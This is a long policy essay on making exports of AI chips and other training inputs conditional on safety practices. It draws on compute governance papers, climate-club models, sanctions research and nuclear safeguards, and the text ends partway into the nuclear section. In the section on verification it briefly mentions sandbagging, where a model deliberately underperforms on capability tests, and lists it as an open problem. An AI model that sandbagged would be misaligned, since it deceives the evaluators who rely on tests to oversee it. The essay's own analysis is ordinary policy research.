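# Making access to AI training inputs conditional on safety practices

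## The inputs to AI training and who controls them

To build an advanced AI model, a developer runs a vast amount of text, images and other data through a neural network on thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the output is good. The developer also needs skilled researchers and customers who will pay for the result. Some of these inputs come from very few places. One Dutch company makes all the machines that print the finest circuits on AI chips. A handful of governments therefore have some influence over who can train the most capable models, and since October 2022 the United States has used this influence mostly to keep the best chips out of China. Governments could also, alone or together, supply chips only to developers or countries that follow safety practices.

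Input conditionality means granting access to something a developer needs only if the developer or its government meets stated terms. Suppose a company in country B wants to buy 50,000 AI chips made in country A. A issues an export licence (government permission to ship a controlled item) on the condition that an independent laboratory tests each of the company's new models before release and sends the results to A. If the company releases an untested model, A stops the next shipment. Here A is the holder, the state that controls the input. The company is the target, whose conduct A hopes to change, though the target could also be B's government. Testing is the demand, the laboratory's results are the check, and the lost shipment is the penalty.

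The arrangement needs all five parts. Without the check, A cannot know when to apply the penalty, and if the company can buy equally good chips elsewhere, the penalty does not hurt it. A's leverage is its ability to change the company's decisions by offering chips or threatening to withdraw them. This leverage depends heavily on how good the alternative chips are, though other factors also affect whether a threat works.

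Conditional access is a middle option between refusing to supply and selling without conditions. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy 2024), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, draws on dozens of interviews with companies, officials and academics to sort American opinion on AI exports into three camps. Supporters of "control" would keep the best chips and models within a small club of close allies, however well outsiders behaved. Supporters of "diffusion" would sell widely and fast, so that US technology is established in foreign markets before Chinese suppliers arrive. Supporters of "leverage" would trade access for concessions, country by country, and only they propose making access to inputs conditional. Conditional access amounts to refusal if no target would accept the demand, and to an ordinary sale if the target already meets it.

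Demands also differ in whether they concern safety or security. Safety demands cover how the developer tests the model, what safeguards it has, and whether accidents become known. Security demands concern who gets hold of the chips and models, and cover theft, military use and diversion, which means passing goods to a buyer or use that the licence forbids. Most of the conditions that governments attach today are security demands. Even if these work, safety demands may not, because a state can often detect a missing chip more easily than a careless test.

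### Comparing the inputs

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) scores the inputs to AI on four properties. An input is detectable if outsiders can notice large-scale use of it, excludable if its owner can keep others from using it, and quantifiable if a regulator can measure it. Its supply chain is concentrated if there are few producers at the key steps.

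| Property | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Researchers | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These scores are judgements, not measurements, and Sastry and colleagues concede that their focus on deep learning, which needs unusually large amounts of computing power, biases the analysis towards chips. Still, the reasons for the top scores are solid. Chips are physical objects. A large training run fills a building that needs its own cooling and a great deal of electricity, and a chip running one developer's work cannot run another's at the same time.

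The supply chain is also very narrow. Sastry and colleagues, whose figures are at least nearly three years old, report that the US firm NVIDIA had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. They also report that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of contract production of the most advanced chips in 2020, with Samsung making the rest. TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits with very short-wave light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US group that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, also lists high-bandwidth memory, a market dominated by two Korean firms and one American firm. These steps are chokepoints, meaning that they have few substitutes, high barriers to entry and no easy technical way round them.

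*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) counts five places whose cooperation would be enough: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, whereas each of the sensitive nuclear goods that supplier states jointly control has between 6 and 59 worldwide. Other states control smaller parts of the supply chain. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) notes that Germany and South Korea purified about 69% of China's silicon, although China is the largest producer of the raw material. It adds that French, Israeli, American and Swedish firms each specialise in a part of the supply chain for photonics (components that carry signals as light). Control over a small part of a supply chain can be lost, though. When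 Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by building up its own producers.

Belfield argues that new generations of chips arrive so fast that a stockpile is soon out of date, so a developer who wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying new ones. The supplier therefore still has something to withhold after each sale, which would not be true if developers only needed to buy once.

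The high scores apply better to chips that the owner rents out than to chips it has sold. Whoever possesses the hardware can disconnect a user, so a state that exports it gives that power to the buyer and can only refuse the next order. Finding the data centre does not help much either, since satellite images of the building don't show what work is done inside. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. Control over large shipments therefore becomes a little less effective each year unless the threshold is lowered.

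Data, by contrast, is hard to withhold. *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) gives several reasons. One developer's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Once data is online, nobody can reliably keep others from getting it, and copying it costs almost nothing. It also fits on a hard drive, so it can change hands unnoticed. Developers can increasingly make their own by having one AI model generate training material for another, and they can do this in secret. Hausenloy and colleagues judged that this synthetic data could not yet replace human-made data but might in the long run. A later abstract by Thakur and Hausenloy, in *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data*, warns that synthetic data may weaken controls on computing power as well as on data.

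Proponents of using data as a control point cite its scarcity. The need for data grows roughly in line with computing power, and by the estimates they use, developers could exhaust the supply of suitable public data some time between 2026 and 2032. But scarcity helps whoever owns the remaining good data, and ownership is scattered among newspapers, photo agencies, labelling firms such as Scale AI, and millions of people who post online. States own little of it, but they do control copyright law. A text and data mining exception, which lets people copy works for computer analysis without the owner's permission, is probably the closest thing to a data input that a government can grant or withdraw.

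Hausenloy and colleagues would build up their controls in three phases.

- They would start with canary tokens. The owner of a dangerous document plants a unique random string in it and registers the string with a regulator, who tells developers privately. Developers must then scan their training data and drop anything that contains it.
- Next come two disclosure rules. Developers above a certain size report their training datasets to a government auditor, and data vendors verify and record who their customers are, as banks do.
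- If necessary, regulators then require developers to filter harmful material out of training data, and to guard datasets and the methods for generating them as closely as they guard model weights.

Hausenloy and colleagues survey ten other measures, including licences and background checks for buyers of dangerous datasets, and proof-of-training-data, a technique for verifying which data went into a model. Most of these measures set requirements or check compliance, and very few include a penalty. Only the licences and background checks come close to letting anyone refuse access, and they cover particular datasets, not most ordinary text. A developer in a country that ignored the scheme would have no reason to scan for canary tokens. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge this problem, since they think the main risk of synthetic data comes from systems outside the rules, and they call for international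 coordination.

Algorithms spread even more easily than data. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method in the 1970s.

Researchers fall in the middle of the table. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier research, few enough that losing a few hundred would hurt. Governments can grant or refuse visas and restrict the work their own citizens do for foreign projects, but civil liberties limit anything beyond that. Sastry and colleagues think those limits are right, and note that talent is hard to measure because citation counts favour older researchers and vary by field. Withholding talent is also an awkward penalty, because a state cannot take back the knowledge of people it has trained or employed. MIRI supports much stricter controls than most. Under its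 preferred agreement, a member state's researchers would break the law by helping banned research anywhere and would risk arrest if they moved abroad to do it, but could get paid placements in safer work instead. Researchers also have bargaining power of their own. Google gave up a US defence contract, Project Maven, after its employees protested.

Market access is an outlet for the product rather than an input, and Sastry and colleagues do not score it. Whoever controls it can still use it as they would an input, since a developer that cannot sell will struggle to pay for its next training run. It looks fairly strong on three of the four properties: a service on public sale is easy to find, revenue is easy to count, and a few large markets matter most to any commercial developer. It is weak on excludability, because a regulator can order a company to stop selling, but once a model's weights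 are public, people can run copies on modest hardware that is hard to trace.

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, accept that software is harder to stop at a border than goods, but still think market access can support an international regime. They cite aviation as a precedent. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries' regulators meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, and can bar the airlines of countries whose regulators do not. The EU's rules for AI models likewise require companies to meet obligations in order to sell in a large market.

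### What a holder could ask for

A holder in late 2026 could draw on four demands already in wide circulation: testing by someone other than the developer, a published framework covering which dangers the developer looks for and how it will respond, reports of serious incidents, and protection of model weights against theft. Weight protection matters for safety because a thief can run a stolen model without its safeguards. Winter-Levy's list of possible terms also includes national AI safety institutes (government bodies that test models), adherence to the G7's Hiroshima commitments for AI companies, identity checks on data-centre customers, and registries of advanced chips. Belfield would add a risk assessment before training starts, arguing that a test of the finished model may come too late if someone has already stolen it.

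Some safety practices are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. An outside test produces a report, although the testers need access to the model and, for some tests, to its internals. Incident reports are hard to check, because a company that reports nothing may have had no incidents or may not have disclosed them. Checking the security of model weights takes expert inspection, and the standard can be far above current practice. The research organisation RAND defines five security levels, and Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company yet met the third, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders.

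Parts of the list are already law in three US states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026) described it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, from 2028.

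These laws are ordinary regulation, in which the state relies on its authority over companies and does not withhold any input. They give whoever controls an input tested wording for its conditions, and an answer to foreign buyers who might complain that they face terms American companies do not. Attaching the same terms to a chip licence would change very little for companies the laws already cover, so the gain would come from developers that no such law covers.

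### Proposals for conditional access

The version closest to existing practice is Winter-Levy's strategy of leverage, in which the United States alone controls access and bargains with each country separately. Its supporters disagree about what to ask for in return. Lennart Heim and Cullen O'Keefe, two researchers on AI policy, would ask only for AI-related commitments, and O'Keefe would limit these to preventing global catastrophe. Others would trade chips for distance from the Chinese firm Huawei, votes at the UN or military bases. These aims compete, because a government that has already made one concession for its chips has less reason to make another. In the deal that allowed Microsoft to supply the Emirati company G42, G42 reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment, and the reported protocols concerned security.

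Winter-Levy also sees practical problems. Washington could overrate its position and lose the deal, and perhaps the market, to China, or underrate it and give away a strategic technology for small concessions. Negotiation takes time, and Microsoft complained repeatedly about this. Fixed chip quotas for each country would be quicker, but one industry source called them a "trustometer", a public ranking of how much Washington trusts each government.

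Belfield first proposes a domestic scheme in which a government would let companies gather enough chips for a frontier training run only if they accepted oversight. This could start with advance notice and grow to include risk assessments, data-centre audits and approval before release. He then extends the idea to states, on the model of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may not export nuclear material to states outside international safeguards. An International AI Agency would set standards and monitor companies and data centres. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would not ship large quantities of top AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. A state that later complied could apply again.

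The scheme would cover less than 1% of high-end chips, and its first step would be a registry of who owns them, which could begin with reports from six companies. Belfield lists several objections to it. It would reward smuggling, encourage rival supply chains, and divide the world into states with permission and states without it, as critics say of the nuclear treaty. It could also antagonise China. He replies to this last objection that current controls already cut off access to the best chips with no way to regain it, whereas his agreement would offer one. That is a fair point about the design, but it offers little reassurance in practice, because he also thinks an agency without China is more likely. The plan also assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever more computing power, and he writes that the case for it would be much weaker if that proved false.

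Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would certify that a state's own regulators meet agreed minimum standards, for instance by licensing the development of any model trained with more than about 10^24 operations (the arithmetic steps in a training run). Leading states should find this easier to accept, since their companies' secrets would stay with national regulators. Certified states would refuse to import products that incorporate AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to them.

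Certification could itself require states to pass these trade restrictions into domestic law. This is clever because punishing a rule-breaker normally takes political effort, which each government hopes another will make. Here punishment would happen by default, and governments would have to organise to prevent it. But the arrangement would be brittle, because the departure of a few large markets could set off a chain of exits. Trager and colleagues also mention, only in a footnote, that certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for chip exports, since other considerations already shape those decisions. A state might do everything the organisation asked and still not get the chips, which makes the offer much less attractive.

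Scher and colleagues at MIRI make the most demanding proposal. Their draft treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, less than the roughly 4 × 10^24 they give for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025. Runs above 10^22 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. The United States and China would lead the coalition, each with a veto.

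Treaty members would gain security and the use of AI infrastructure for permitted purposes. MIRI's post on states outside the treaty also lists technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries. Non-members would get no chips or chip-making equipment, and members would ban imports of their AI services. If a non-member kept working towards superintelligence, members could escalate from sanctions to sabotage.

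Other proposals reward compliant developers with the right to train frontier models. Under this plan nobody has that right, so the reward is the use of existing AI and of narrow, safe applications. That could appeal to a state with no prospect of leading the AI race, but it offers little to a government that expects superintelligence to bring decisive power. For such a government, the treaty relies on threats. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist, and propose building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency measures.

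## Bargaining models and the record of sanctions

All of these proposals work only if the target would rather accept the terms than lose its supply. A short inequality shows when that is likely. Let V be the value of access to the target and S the value of its best substitute. A target that loses access loses V − S, not V, because it can fall back on the substitute. Let p be the chance that the holder catches a breach and punishes it by ending access, and C the cost of complying. A target that cares only about these amounts complies if

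C < p × (V − S)

Suppose a company expects to earn $10 billion from using foreign AI chips. The terms of sale require outside testing and some delay to its releases, which would cost it $0.3 billion. It thinks it has an even chance of losing the supply if it cheats. Other chips would earn it $7 billion, so the expected loss from cheating is half of the $3 billion difference, or $1.5 billion. That is five times the cost of complying, so the company complies. Now suppose the other chips improve and would earn it $9.5 billion. The expected loss from cheating falls to $0.25 billion, and the company does slightly better by cheating. These figures are invented, but in this example the company cheats once the substitute is worth more than $9.4 billion, even though the foreign chips are as valuable as before and the inspectors are as good.

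The inequality also sets a minimum standard for inspection, because p must exceed C / (V − S). This threshold is 10% when the substitute is worth $7 billion and 60% when it is worth $9.5 billion. A holder with a very strong chokepoint can therefore get by with poor inspection, which matters a lot for safety demands because they are harder to check than most security demands.

The target also has to believe that complying will keep the supply coming. Let q be the chance that the holder cuts off a target that did comply, either by mistake or over an unrelated dispute. The target then complies if C < (p − q) × (V − S). With the $7 billion substitute, a q of 0.4 removes the incentive to comply, because (0.5 − 0.4) × $3 billion is $0.3 billion, which equals the cost of compliance. Certified states in Trager and colleagues' proposal would face a high q, because they might meet every standard and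 still not get chips.

### Whether the holder would carry out the threat

The holder makes a similar calculation. If it punishes a breach, it loses sales, the support of its own exporters and sometimes the goodwill of an ally, but it gains some extra safety and a reputation for carrying out its threats. If the losses outweigh the gains, the target will expect the holder to let the breach pass, and p will be close to zero however good the inspectors are.

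For instance, suppose that cutting off a company that cheats would cost the holder $1 billion and bring it safety worth $0.4 billion. If that company is the only buyer, the threat to cut it off isn't credible. If ten other buyers are watching, and keeping each of them compliant is worth another $0.1 billion to the holder, the total benefit of punishing the breach rises to $1.4 billion. That exceeds the cost, so the threat becomes credible.

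A good substitute therefore gives the target less to lose and makes the holder more reluctant to act, because the holder is more likely to lose the customer for good.

This simple model treats S as fixed, but a target that expects a cut-off will start improving its substitute, so each use of the threat may weaken the next. The model also works badly for a government that expects AI to bring decisive power, because such a government would consider slowing down worse than any plausible loss of chips.

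### Coalitions and the climate club

When several states control parts of a supply chain, each would like the others to bear the cost of refusing to sell. Climate policy has the same free-riding problem, since each country pays for its own emission cuts while most of the benefit goes to others. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the Yale economist William Nordhaus quantified both the problem and a possible solution.

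In his simplest model, a country with a share θ of world output sets a carbon price of θ × γ, where γ is the worldwide damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide. The country ignores the rest of the damage because other countries suffer it. The average price across the world is γ times the sum of the squared shares. With ten equal countries, that is a tenth of γ, the best price for the world as a whole. With countries' actual sizes, it is about 12%.

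Voluntary treaties barely improve on this. If countries are identical, only coalitions of two or three members are stable in the model, because each new member raises the price the group ought to charge, and with it the saving from dropping out.

Nordhaus proposes a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon went into the goods. The tariff is meant to make staying out expensive. He tested the idea on a model of the world economy with 15 regions, using 44 combinations of four target prices ($12.50, $25, $50 and $100 per ton) and eleven tariffs from 0 to 10%. In the model, each region joins if that serves its own interest. An algorithm searched for a coalition that no group of regions could gain by changing, and found one in 38 of the 44 cases.

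With no tariff, no region joins. At target carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, a tariff of about 2% is enough to bring in every region. At $50, a tariff of 5% or more secures over 90% of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff does not bring in every region, and at medium tariffs the global average carbon price is lower than with a $50 target, because most countries prefer to pay the tariff.

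His worked example for the United States assumes all other rich countries have joined at $25. Without a tariff, the United States gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4% tariff, it loses $8.6 billion by staying out and gains $35.5 billion by joining. Most of the change comes from trade, because the tariffs benefit the members that charge them and hurt the non-members that face them.

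The failure at $100 is the most useful result for AI. For a country that bears a tenth of the world's damage, a $25 target means raising its carbon price from $2.50 to $25, and a $100 target means raising it from $10 to $100. The cost of joining, C, rises steeply, but the penalty for staying out, V − S, is the same. A coalition that asks for published frameworks and outside tests is probably like the $25 club. One that asks its members to stop developing more capable AI, as MIRI's would, asks for much more with the same chips to withhold.

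Several of Nordhaus's assumptions fit AI badly, though.

- A tariff earns money for the country that charges it, at least while the tariff is small. Refusing to sell chips loses money, so an AI coalition would face the problem of the unbelievable threat that the climate club avoids. A coalition that also taxed or barred AI services from non-members would be closer to his design.
- He assumes that non-members do not retaliate, and would amend trade law to forbid it. A large state that could not buy chips might well hold back something that the coalition needs.
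- A carbon price is one number that anyone can compare across countries. There is no comparable number for safe development, and two governments could both claim to require "independent testing" while one of them required almost nothing.
- In the model each ton does the same harm, so a club with most of the world in it achieves most of the benefit. If one careless developer could cause a catastrophe, a coalition with 90% of the world's computing power might achieve much less than 90% of the benefit. Nordhaus says that damage with a catastrophic threshold raises a different set of issues, which he did not model.

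He also leaves out side payments among members, because they make coalitions unstable. Suppose three countries gain 300 from cooperating, the treaty gives each of them 100, and a majority can change the terms. Two of them can then agree to take 110 each and leave 80 for the third, and some pair could upset any other division in the same way. Chip quotas that a coalition negotiates separately for each country would be side payments of this kind, whereas a single set of terms for every country would be harder to undo.

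The club can include members on unequal terms. Iverson (2024) adds a second tier, whose members must price carbon at a fixed fraction of the first tier's average or face tariffs. First-tier countries then cut emissions more, because each cut they make leads the second tier to cut too. In his model the stable first tier consists of only the United States and the European Union, and the arrangement achieves 4.5 times the emission cuts of uncoordinated policy, though only a third of the best level. A small group of chip-producing states could similarly ask buyers to take on a fraction of the safety duties it imposes on its own developers. This would also answer the complaint that exporters demand from others what they don't do themselves.

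### Networks with a few hubs

The inequality takes V − S as given. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, 2019) explains where this difference comes from. New participants in a network tend to connect to whoever already has the most connections, so a few hubs eventually handle most of the traffic. SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send each other payment instructions, began operating in 1977 with about 500 firms in 22 countries. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Banks built it to save time and money, but it also gave considerable power to the governments with legal authority over it.

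Farrell and Newman divide that power into two effects. Through the panopticon effect, a government watches what passes through the hub, which raises p because it sees more breaches. Through the chokepoint effect, it shuts others out, which raises V − S. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence more generally as using a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

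To gain either kind of power, a state with a hub on its territory also needs suitable laws and agencies. The United States had both in finance. On the internet, it had the legal means to collect data from American companies but lacked the means to make them cut other countries off, and several administrations thought an open internet served American interests better anyway. SWIFT has its headquarters in the EU, but the EU has no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office, and it used SWIFT against other states only when its members agreed unanimously. A state with a chokepoint in chip-making could be in the same position. Where several states each control a hub, as in the chip supply chain, they have to act together.

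The theory fits rented computing power better than exported chips. Every payment message passes through SWIFT, so the authorities can inspect or block each one. A cloud provider is in a similar position, whereas a chip exporter handles each chip only once. Farrell and Newman note that the oil market has too many suppliers to have a single point of control, and the same is true of most training data.

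Their evidence is two case histories, which they call a "plausibility probe", and both cases are networks that carry messages. They only mention seeing similar patterns in some global supply chains. Hubs attract users because they are convenient, and users may leave if governments make the hubs dangerous to use. When the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, the decision seems to have led Beijing to rethink its reliance on foreign chip makers. That reaction raised S for every later threat that involved chips.

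### What sets the chance of getting caught

For a safety practice, p is the chance that the holder discovers a breach multiplied by the chance that it then acts. If auditors would notice 40% of skipped tests and the holder would punish half of those it heard about, p is 0.2. In the earlier example, this is still enough to deter a breach with the poor substitute, where the expected loss is $0.6 billion, but far too little with the good one, where the expected loss is $0.1 billion.

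*Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 review by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, lists claims that outsiders can check now or in the near future: how much computing power a developer has and what it uses it for, where the chips are, where the training data came from, and whether the developer followed its declared procedures for safety tests and safeguards. The board does not think outsiders can reliably verify what goes on inside a model, because the science of interpreting models is not good enough. So a holder of training inputs can demand that a company run certain tests and apply certain safeguards, with some hope of checking that it did, but cannot usefully demand that the model be safe.

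That limits how much the condition can improve safety. A company may run every test on the list carelessly, or a model may deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, known as sandbagging. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues count sandbagging among the open problems in evaluating models.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes four ways to check on AI developers. Auditors can visit if the developer allows it, software can keep records that are hard to falsify, hardware can attest to what a chip has done, and whistleblower protection laws can make it safer for employees to report what their company really does.

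Model evaluations can sometimes be done without revealing secrets. Recent chips have a feature called confidential computing, which lets a developer supply a private model and an evaluator supply private test questions. Both sides first inspect the code that will run the test. The chip then runs it and releases only the result, so neither side sees the other's material. The board warns that this is unlikely to be secure against every government's hackers. Estimates for developing more ambitious verification hardware, for use between states, range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to never.

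Its most relevant idea ties checking to supply, much as Belfield's scheme does, but has cloud providers do the checking. A provider would confirm that a developer had given notice of a large training run before supplying the computing power, and only certified developers from participating countries could get it. This would help with both parts of p, since the firm that checks the paperwork also controls the supply. But the notice shows that a developer has registered its run, and gives little indication of how carefully it will test the model afterwards. A developer could also rent computing power in a country outside the scheme, which the board acknowledges as a way round some of these checks.

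Harack and colleagues are more pessimistic about the present. They assume the worst on several points, for example that developers can train large models across many small data centres, and that states will want to use AI for secret work while still being subject to inspection. On those assumptions, they conclude that states cannot yet verify each other's compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. One verification scheme would need special-purpose hardware in data centres and a jointly checked facility to run confidential computations.

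The two reviews differ partly because they concern different relationships. A friendly government that admits auditors can probably convince a holder that its companies ran the required tests. A rival that hides its work cannot yet be held to many commitments. Harack and colleagues think that an agreement to share AI chips is verifiable today if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. Rules on what those chips compute are much harder to verify, and most safety demands resemble such rules.

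The second part of p, the chance that the holder acts, is also likely to be lower for safety. A missing chip is a plain breach, but whether a test was thorough enough is a matter of judgement, so a holder that would prefer to keep selling can give the buyer the benefit of the doubt. The holder will also sometimes wrongly penalise a buyer that did comply, which raises q.

### The record of sanctions

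The largest body of evidence on threats to cut off trade comes from economic sanctions. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) studied 174 cases from the First World War to 2000 and judged that about a third succeeded. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning state got what it wanted and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. A partly successful outcome therefore counts if sanctions contributed substantially, even if other pressures also mattered. They explained in Cato Unbound that pleasing voters at home does not count.

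The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined an earlier edition of this dataset in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997). That edition counted 40 successes in 115 cases, and Pape accepted five of them. He argued that 18 of the others were settled by force or the threat of it, 8 showed no evidence that the target gave in, 6 were not really sanctions, and 3 were unclear. By his count, the success rate falls from 34% to about 4%.

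Much of the gap arises because Pape asked whether sanctions work on their own, while Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether they help. Kimberly Ann Elliott, a co-author of the study, defended it in the same journal, and Pape maintained his position in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*. Pape's question is the better one for input conditionality because, apart from MIRI's treaty, no proposal would back a testing requirement with military force. However, he excludes disputes over trade itself, where he agrees that economic pressure can work. In his terms, threatening China over human rights is a sanction and threatening it over copyright is a trade war. A safety condition on a chip sale is somewhere between the two. Current American controls on chips for China resemble what he calls a strategic embargo, which denies a rival critical goods to hold back its military and does not depend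 on the rival changing its mind.

The average success rate also hides large differences. This is the percentage of successes that Hufbauer and colleagues report, by the sanctioning state's goal and its earlier relations with the target:

| Goal | Cordial | Neutral | Antagonistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modest policy change | 50 | 68 | 13 |
| Regime change | 46 | 22 | 15 |
| Stopping a military adventure | 20 | 33 | 0 |
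| Weakening the target's military | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Other major policy change | 56 | 29 | 0 |
| All goals | 46 | 33 | 19 |

Friendly countries give in to sanctions more often than hostile ones, because they have more to lose and worry less that one concession will invite the next demand. Seven of the nine successes against hostile targets involved military force or the threat of it. Sanctions with modest goals, such as freeing a political prisoner, succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 30% for all others. Successful sanctions cost the target 3.3% of its national income on average, and failed ones 1.6%. Successful sanctions were also shorter, at 4.4 years against 8.4, probably because targets find new suppliers and allies over time. The relative size of the sender's and target's economies made little difference.

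Some of these cells contain very few cases. The link between trade volume and success is seldom statistically significant even in the study's own regressions, and other researchers who reanalysed an earlier version of the data found most of the relationships insignificant. The pattern for friends and enemies seems the safest to rely on, because it is large and the inequality predicts it. A close trading partner has a high V − S, and an enemy usually sees giving in as a large loss.

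### Threats that never had to be carried out

Datasets of sanctions have a selection problem. A target that can see that defiance will leave it worse off than compliance should give in when threatened, or never misbehave at all. Governments therefore mostly end up imposing sanctions on targets that had already decided they could bear them. For this reason, game theorists who study sanctions have argued that most successes should come at the threat stage.

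The effect can be large. Suppose governments threaten 100 targets and 60 give in at once. The other 40 face sanctions, and 10 of them give in later. Someone who studies only the imposed sanctions will find a success rate of 25%, though 70 of the 100 targets gave in. Hufbauer and colleagues include some cases that never went beyond a threat, but historians are much less likely to hear about a quiet warning than an embargo.

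Nicholas Miller (2014) applied this reasoning to nuclear weapons in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, using a worldwide sample of states from 1950 to 2000 and a separate dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions. Unlike the earlier studies, he measures whether sanctions deter states from starting weapons programmes as well as whether they stop existing ones. In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible. Miller argues that this deterred states that depended heavily on the United States, so those that still started programmes were mostly isolated regimes with little to lose. Sanctions against these regimes usually failed, which made the whole policy look less effective than it was.

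This is probably the most encouraging evidence for input conditionality, because the holder set out the rule and the penalty in advance. Hufbauer and colleagues describe cases that also support it, in which South Korea and Taiwan gave up plants for reprocessing nuclear fuel in the mid-1970s after only mild American pressure. But deterrence is hard to prove, because a state that never starts a weapons programme may have feared sanctions or may never have wanted the bomb. States that depend on the United States often also have American military protection, which is itself a reason not to want the bomb, and which a seller of chips would not necessarily provide.

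### From sanctions to conditional supply

Conditional supply has some advantages over the typical sanction. The buyer learns the terms before it signs, so it can accept them as part of a purchase without appearing to surrender. Pape thinks sanctions fail largely because nationalism makes people willing to suffer rather than obey foreigners. That resistance should be weaker when a government signs a contract, although it could return in full when the holder of the inputs tries to enforce it.

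The likely targets are also relatively favourable. Most governments that would accept safety terms for American chips have cordial or neutral relations with Washington, and a requirement to test models is a fairly modest demand. Half or more of the attempts in the sanctions record succeeded under those conditions. China is antagonistic, autocratic and very large, and its government sees AI as important to national power. In the same record, 13% of attempts to win a modest concession from an antagonistic target succeeded, and none succeeded in winning a major one, leaving aside attempts to weaken the target's military or change its regime.

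The penalty would be much smaller than under a typical sanction. In the example with the $7 billion substitute, losing access costs a country with a $500 billion economy $3 billion, or 0.6% of national income. Hufbauer and colleagues found that even failed sanctions over modest goals cost the target 1.1% on average. But compliance costs the same country only 0.06% of its income, and governments have rarely used sanctions to demand so little. The inequality depends on the ratio of the penalty to the cost of compliance, so a small penalty can be enough for a small demand.

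Withholding new chips would also take effect slowly. The buyer keeps the chips it already has, so its loss grows over a year or two as newer ones reach its competitors, and in that time it can look for another supplier. Hufbauer and colleagues advise governments to impose sanctions quickly and at full strength because gradual pressure gives the target time to adjust. Renting out computing power instead of selling chips avoids the delay.

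The sanctions record probably gives too optimistic a picture of safety demands in one respect, because compliance with them is harder to verify. When a government demands the release of a prisoner, everyone can see whether the prisoner is free. But a developer that agrees to test its models can do the testing badly and still produce the paperwork, and the holder of the inputs may count that as a success for years.

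## Nuclear supply in exchange for safeguards

Nuclear trade is the closest precedent for input conditionality. Since the 1950s, a few states have sold reactors and fuel to buyers who promise not to use them to make bombs, and over time the sellers have added inspections to verify this. These conditions are security demands because they aim to prevent diversion to weapons. They have been in place long enough to show what happens when sellers change their terms, a buyer finds another seller, or a seller is too eager to make the sale.

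### What the inspectors check

Safeguards are the accounting and inspection of nuclear material, mostly by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A plant's operator records every batch of uranium or plutonium that arrives, leaves or changes form, and the government reports the totals. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, and install seals and cameras to show whether anyone moves it between visits. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should hold 520 kg. If the inspectors find 519 kg, they must judge whether the missing kilogram is due to measurement error or theft.

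The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so one missing kilogram is a small worry. Measuring material to detect losses works less well at large plants. A plant that handles 8,000 kg a year and measures to within 1% could lose 80 kg, enough for roughly ten bombs, within its margin of error. This is one reason suppliers worry about reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. They also worry about enrichment, which concentrates the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, because a small plant is easy to hide. Both technologies can supply either a power station or a weapons programme.

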